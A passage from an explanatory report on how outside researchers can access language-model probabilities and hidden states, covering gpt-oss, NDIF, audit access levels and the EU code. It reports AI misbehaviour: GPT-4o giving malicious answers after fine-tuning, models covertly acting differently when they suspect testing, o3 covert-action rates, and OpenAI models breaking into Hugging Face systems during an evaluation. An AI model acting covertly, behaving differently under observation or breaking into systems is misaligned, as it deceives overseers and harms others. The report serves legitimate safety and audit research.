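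GPT-4o's API returns log probabilities for the tokens it generates, which are the only ones this method needs. A researcher could therefore calculate the same correlation from GPT-4o's own output and check how often the open models' vote matches it, but this check is not possible for GPT-6.2.

### When a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate is useful for studying the items themselves, such as which exam questions are hard or which texts are garbled. Researchers can check a surrogate's suitability in advance, even if the closed model returns only text, by giving both models questions with known answers and calculating how strongly their successes correlate. If the correlation is low, the surrogate's probabilities are probably a poor guide to the closed model's errors.

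Researchers cannot use an open-weight model to answer questions about the closed model itself. Suppose GPT-4's training data included an obscure local newspaper and Llama 2's did not. Llama 2 would give a low probability to facts from that newspaper, although GPT-4 might give them a high one. Researchers also cannot use Llama 2's probabilities to find out whether GPT-4 was trained on a particular novel, because those probabilities depend on Llama 2's own training data.

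Minimal pairs also test only the model they are run on. If Llama 2 gives "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" a higher probability than the version with "is", the result is correct for Llama 2 but doesn't show whether GPT-4 would do the same.

### OpenAI's own open-weight models

Researchers who want hidden states from a recent OpenAI model have had one option since August 2025, when the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives many of the details that the company keeps secret for its closed models:

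| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts in each layer | 128 | 32 |
| Memory needed | One 80 GB graphics processor | 16 GB |

The experts are alternative versions of the feed-forward block. For each token, the model selects only four of them in every layer, which is why it uses so few of its parameters at a time.

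With the weights, researchers can do everything from prompt scoring to activation patching. They can also see the models' reasoning text, so they can measure the probability of an answer after a particular piece of reasoning, then edit the reasoning and see how the probability changes. OpenAI's closed reasoning models don't allow either step.

The gpt-oss models use the tokenizer OpenAI made for GPT-4o and o4-mini, with some extra tokens to mark the parts of a conversation. Ordinary text splits into the same tokens, so a researcher can compare a top-20 list from GPT-4o with gpt-oss's full distribution entry by entry. To train the models to reason, OpenAI used techniques similar to those it used for o3. It also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove some hazardous biological and chemical material from the training data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company's most advanced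 internal models also informed the training.

On a test of graduate-level science, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%, close to o4-mini's 81.4% and o3's 83.3%. The gap was wider on a general knowledge exam in Swahili, where gpt-oss-120b scored 72.3% and o4-mini scored 81.3%.

It is unclear how similar the gpt-oss models are internally to OpenAI's closed models, because OpenAI has not published the number of layers, the width or the training data of GPT-4o, o3 or any later closed model. Goldman (2025) notes in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself. The gpt-oss models are text-only, and their training data ends in June 2024.

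A further problem for linguists is that gpt-oss does not replace davinci-002. OpenAI released only the finished reasoning models, without the base models they came from, and it trained these reasoning models to expect text in a special conversation format. A researcher can still feed in a bare sentence and add up the log probabilities of its tokens, but the result may partly reflect how unusual such input is for the model.

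OpenAI does not seem to have released a successor to gpt-oss. *Open Language Models*, a lecture from October 2026 (Lambert, 2026), lists gpt-oss as the only OpenAI entry in a timeline of important open-weight models. OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to test its new chip in August 2026 (*Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*).

### Studying very large models without a large computer

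Many open-weight models are too big for most researchers to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of graphics memory, spread over many processors on several machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that most of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Better open models were already available, so they suspect that cost and engineering were part of the reason.

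Their answer is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that keeps large open models loaded on a supercomputer. Researchers use it through nnsight, a free software library. An experiment works like this:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names a point inside the model and says whether to read the numbers there or replace them.
2. The library does not run this code at once. It turns the code into a graph of operations and sends the graph to the server.
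3. The server runs the model on the researcher's text and carries out the extra operations when it reaches the chosen points.
4. The server sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save.

In one example, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the text "The truth is the" and set three numbers inside one feed-forward block to 10. The model then continued with "lie" instead of "truth". In nnsight, the intervention takes three lines of code.

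For activation patching, the server would likewise swap the hidden states and return only the log probabilities of "are" and "is". Petals, an older service, has to send the hidden states to the researcher's computer and back, and it was much slower than NDIF in a direct comparison. Many people can share one copy of a model because each person's changes apply only to their own run.

Researchers cannot use a value from a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same run, because the model has already computed the earlier layer. NDIF also hosts only open models, so researchers cannot use it to examine GPT-4's internals.

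NDIF's service is free. According to its *The Fabric*, researchers with an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States can use NDIF's computers, and anyone can use nnsight on their own hardware. People who do not write code can use a browser version. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss-20b among the available models. A researcher with only a laptop can therefore read the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, but not those of the models OpenAI sells.

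### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Some research questions can be answered without GPT. Wang and colleagues showed that hidden states can hold information about grammar that sentence probabilities do not capture well. Six open models are enough to show that this happens in language models, but whether it also happens in GPT-6 depends on how much models differ.

Some findings give reason to expect similarities between models. The probe's advantage on BLiMP held in all six models, and early layers' advantage in predicting key-press reading times appeared across the 21 models of Kuribayashi and colleagues. Huh and colleagues argued more generally in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. They compared which inputs different models represent as close neighbours, and found that better language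 models agreed more with vision models. But the agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Models can represent information in similar ways without having the same individual neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) reported that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that responded to the same inputs in GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. A finding about one neuron therefore probably won't transfer to another model, though a finding about how a model arranges information as a whole may.

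Size and tuning also change the results. Larger models fit human reading times worse when researchers look only at the last layer. Song and colleagues found that probabilities gave better grammar judgments than prompting for models below 70 billion parameters, but prompting worked better for larger ones. In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, tuning raised the average calibration error of Llama 2's answer probabilities from 0.148 to 0.226. Studying only small base models would therefore give a misleading picture of large tuned ones, such as the current GPT models.

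A sensible precaution is to repeat an experiment on open models of several sizes, from several developers, in both base and tuned versions. If the result holds in all of them, it is a reasonable guess for GPT. If it changes steadily with size, researchers can't safely extend the trend to a closed model of unknown size. They can also test some predictions against GPT's answers. For example, if the hidden states of open models suggest that they confuse two constructions, GPT's answers should show the same confusion. A match would support the idea that the models work alike, though different mechanisms can produce the same mistake.

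### The gap between open and closed models

Open models are close behind closed ones on the usual benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the top closed model. Mozilla estimates by two different measures that open models are about four months behind, and notes that this gap resets with every release cycle. OpenAI released the first GPT-6 model two days after that ranking.

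Researchers who want to study a highly capable model can use an open-weight model, provided they can get the computing power to run it. However, they often won't know what data it was trained on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. Researchers who also need the data can use models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers publish it.

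A four-month gap means that the open model has reached a total score that closed models reached four months earlier, but the models may have reached it in different ways. Two models that each score 80% might miss the same fifth of the questions. They might also miss completely different fifths, so that one is right and the other wrong on 40% of the test.

Models with similar test scores can differ internally. Using software tools, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored 97.9% and 98.7% on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. But the larger model has more than five times as many parameters, four times as many experts in each layer, and 36 layers instead of 24. If a researcher found that the larger model carries out some step of a calculation in layer 30, the smaller model would have to do that step in an earlier layer or in another way.

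## Arrangements that give outside researchers deeper access

OpenAI's researchers can read the hidden states of its closed GPT models and have published studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o that outsiders could not have done. OpenAI gives some outside safety evaluators more than its public API offers, mainly early models and reasoning text, but its accounts of these arrangements don't mention log probabilities or hidden states. An EU code that OpenAI has signed lists logits and hidden states among the access evaluators should get where appropriate. The code covers tests for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it doesn't help linguists who want to test a model on minimal pairs.

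### What OpenAI's own researchers can do

Most of the numbers in a hidden state mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's hidden states, which they took from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. For a hidden state x, the autoencoder computes

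x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc · (x − b)) + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible.

Many features responded to patterns that people could quickly recognise, but they did not capture everything. When the team replaced GPT-4's real hidden states with the reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of its computing power. OpenAI released its code, autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2, and a viewer for the GPT-4 features. Outsiders can browse those features, but they can't run a new sentence through GPT-4 to see which ones respond.

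Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used the same technique to explain why GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, a result found by Betley and colleagues outside OpenAI. The OpenAI team read hidden states from GPT-4o's middle layer before and after such fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly affected the behaviour. Adding one of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, to the original GPT-4o's hidden states made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' hidden states suppressed such answers. The feature sometimes revealed the problem before the models' answers did. The paper's appendix includes the training data and prompt templates, so others can repeat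 the fine-tuning on an open-weight model, but they can't repeat the measurements inside GPT-4o.

### Which methods need which access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what an outside auditor can do with each kind of access:

| Method | Least access it needs |
|---|---|
| Test sets and hand-written prompts | Text output |
| Automated searches for failures, guided by token probabilities | Output probabilities |
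| Automated searches guided by gradients | Gradients |
| Interpretability, and tests that alter hidden states | Weights or hidden states |
| Further training to look for dormant abilities | Fine-tuning |
| Checks for flaws in the training data | The data and its documentation |

A gradient shows how much the output would change if each input or parameter changed slightly.

Casper and colleagues argue that text alone can reveal a failure but can't establish that there are none. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please users who say they are conservative or liberal. The auditor can collect examples from the model's text, but access to hidden states would also allow them to train probes to detect the user's politics. If no probe succeeded, the model would probably not be adapting to them. In practice, a probe would probably succeed, because the hidden states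 will almost certainly reflect what the user has just said, and its success would not show that the model uses the information.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for text-only access as the necessary minimum because it carries less risk, allows the same test to be used on any model, and shows how the system behaves in use. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access, but trained probes and sentence scoring always require it.

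More recently, the argument for access to hidden states has centred on models that notice they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. The model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's analysis of its hidden states found unspoken signs of this 6.5% of the time. The second figure depends on the accuracy of the tools used, and there is no independent record of what the model had registered to check it against. Apollo, which tests models for deception, would also benefit from the access it recommends. Still, an evaluator who can read only text cannot look for the unspoken cases.

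*Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests giving outside researchers "minimal sufficient access" through a controlled interface. It distinguishes between sampling from a model, inspecting it, modifying it and fine-tuning it. Under minimal sufficient access, a minimal-pair study should get only one log probability for each token of its sentences. The grammaticality probes that researchers trained on open models in 2026 would need one hidden state per sentence from each layer of interest. Activation patching would also need permission to change hidden states during a run, but none of these studies needs a copy of the weights.

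### What OpenAI offers researchers and evaluators

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program awards up to $1,000 of API credit, valid for a year, for any publicly available model. OpenAI lists interpretability among the programme's interests and asks how models work "mechanistically". But recipients get only the access that other customers can buy, which does not include hidden states or prompt scoring. At davinci's last price, $1,000 would have been enough to score the whole BLiMP benchmark about 37 times.

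OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models before release, and its *Economic Research Exchange* lets researchers request data on how people use its products.

Evaluators who work under contract get more access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists early versions of models, versions with fewer safety measures, selected internal test results and, for several organisations, direct access to the model's reasoning text. The evaluation groups METR and Apollo have been able to read that reasoning since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The playbook also mentions "other intermediate artifacts" without defining them, so some evaluators may receive more than OpenAI has described.

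At least one joint project, between Apollo and OpenAI, involved editing a model's reasoning text as well as reading it. The project studied the reasoning model o3, whose reasoning text the public API does not display. Apollo reports that removing passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

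Government institutes have also received special access. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and the reasoning text of its internal safety monitors. This cooperation is voluntary, and as of August 2026 Britain had not announced any mandatory pre-release testing (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

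### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out one way to meet them. Appendix 3.4 requires companies to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where "appropriate", teams should be able to see the model's activations (its hidden states), its gradients, and its logits or similar raw outputs. The appendix also lists reasoning text and the model version with the fewest safety measures, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

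Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to outsiders. Companies "will provide independent external evaluators with adequate access, information, time, and other resources", and the text refers to Appendix 3.4 for what counts as adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) accordingly includes logits and activations in the access external evaluators should get. Apollo describes the list as a standard for in-house teams and asks for outsiders to have equivalent access. The cross-reference supports the Future of Life Institute's reading, but because of the word "appropriate", a company could still argue that a given test doesn't need logits. Under the code, companies are also to consider the security risks of deeper access.

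Charnock and colleagues interpret the code's "state of the art" standard as matching the grey-box level of their scheme, which includes logits, and its "more innovative" processes as matching the white-box level. They expect the standards to change over time.

The code protects only evaluations of what it calls systemic risks, so it does not cover studies of grammar or reading times. It specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk being evaluated. A company may do without one if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

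Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI as a signatory. An August 2026 copy of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the same wording in both appendices. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the underlying rules, including by demanding access to models, on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

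The rules took effect in August 2025. Enforcement starts in August 2026 for models released after the rules took effect and in August 2027 for models already on the market, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* from AICEP, Portugal's trade agency. The 2026 date applies to GPT-5 and the GPT-6 models. The 2027 date applies to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI plans to shut those models down seven months earlier. There is no public sign so far that the code has led OpenAI to give any evaluator logits or hidden states.

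### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is theft. Log probabilities can already leak a model's width and, up to an unknown transformation, its final matrix. Hidden states could make this worse. If a researcher has both the last hidden states H and the matching logits Q = W·H, then

W = Q · H⁻¹

for any set of positions that makes H square and invertible. With a width of 4,096, that takes 4,096 suitable positions and gives the final matrix exactly. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of problem, in which a product of weights and activations lets someone reconstruct parameters that the company never shared. OpenAI could close this particular gap by serving hidden states only from the middle layers, where the grammaticality probes usually worked best anyway.

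Casper and colleagues mainly propose an interface that lets auditors run their own methods on a model without being able to copy its parameters. They say this would allow every method in their table that works on the model itself. NDIF already runs a service of this kind for open-weight models, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Another proposal is to let auditors develop their tests on a mock model and have the company run the finished code on the real one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models would be obvious choices for the mock model.

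The EU code suggests limiting the rate of output to protect against parameter theft. Such a limit could still allow ordinary research. Training the grammaticality probe took one hidden state from each of 100,000 sentences. If each hidden state had 12,288 numbers, as in the largest GPT-3, and each number took two bytes, the data for one layer would take about 2.5 gigabytes. That GPT-3 model's 175 billion parameters would take 350 gigabytes at the same precision. A cap between these two amounts would slow copying of the full model without stopping the study, though it would not prevent someone from calculating the final matrix, which needs far less data.

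For work that is too sensitive for remote access, auditors could visit the company. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site visits are expensive and would suit safety audits better than psycholinguistic studies of reading time.

Companies also worry about the staff time that outside access requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a single liaison and following shared standards, so that companies would not have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch. Staff time is a stronger objection to sharing hidden states than to prompt scoring, which OpenAI sold as an ordinary API feature for years.

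The think tank RUSI found no common framework for granting or revoking access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. RUSI considered the ability to alter a model's internals especially dangerous, because an attacker could corrupt the model permanently without anyone noticing. Even so, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, recommend that security concerns should not block safety-critical evaluation.

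Most of the research that has lost access to GPT models would not need to alter the models. Prompt scoring and trained probes require only reading numbers, and activation patching can work on a temporary copy of the hidden states that the server discards after each run. A model that is scoring a sentence also writes no text and uses no tools, so these studies avoid the kind of accident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when its models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

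Confidentiality is easier to handle by contract. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and logs of everything an evaluator does. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

But contracts can also restrict what researchers publish. OpenAI requires its evaluators to submit their work for approval, and one contract excerpt it has published treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another excerpt exempts results from publicly available model versions. Under terms like these, OpenAI could block the publication of log probabilities from an unreleased model, and other researchers would need their own contracts to repeat the measurements.
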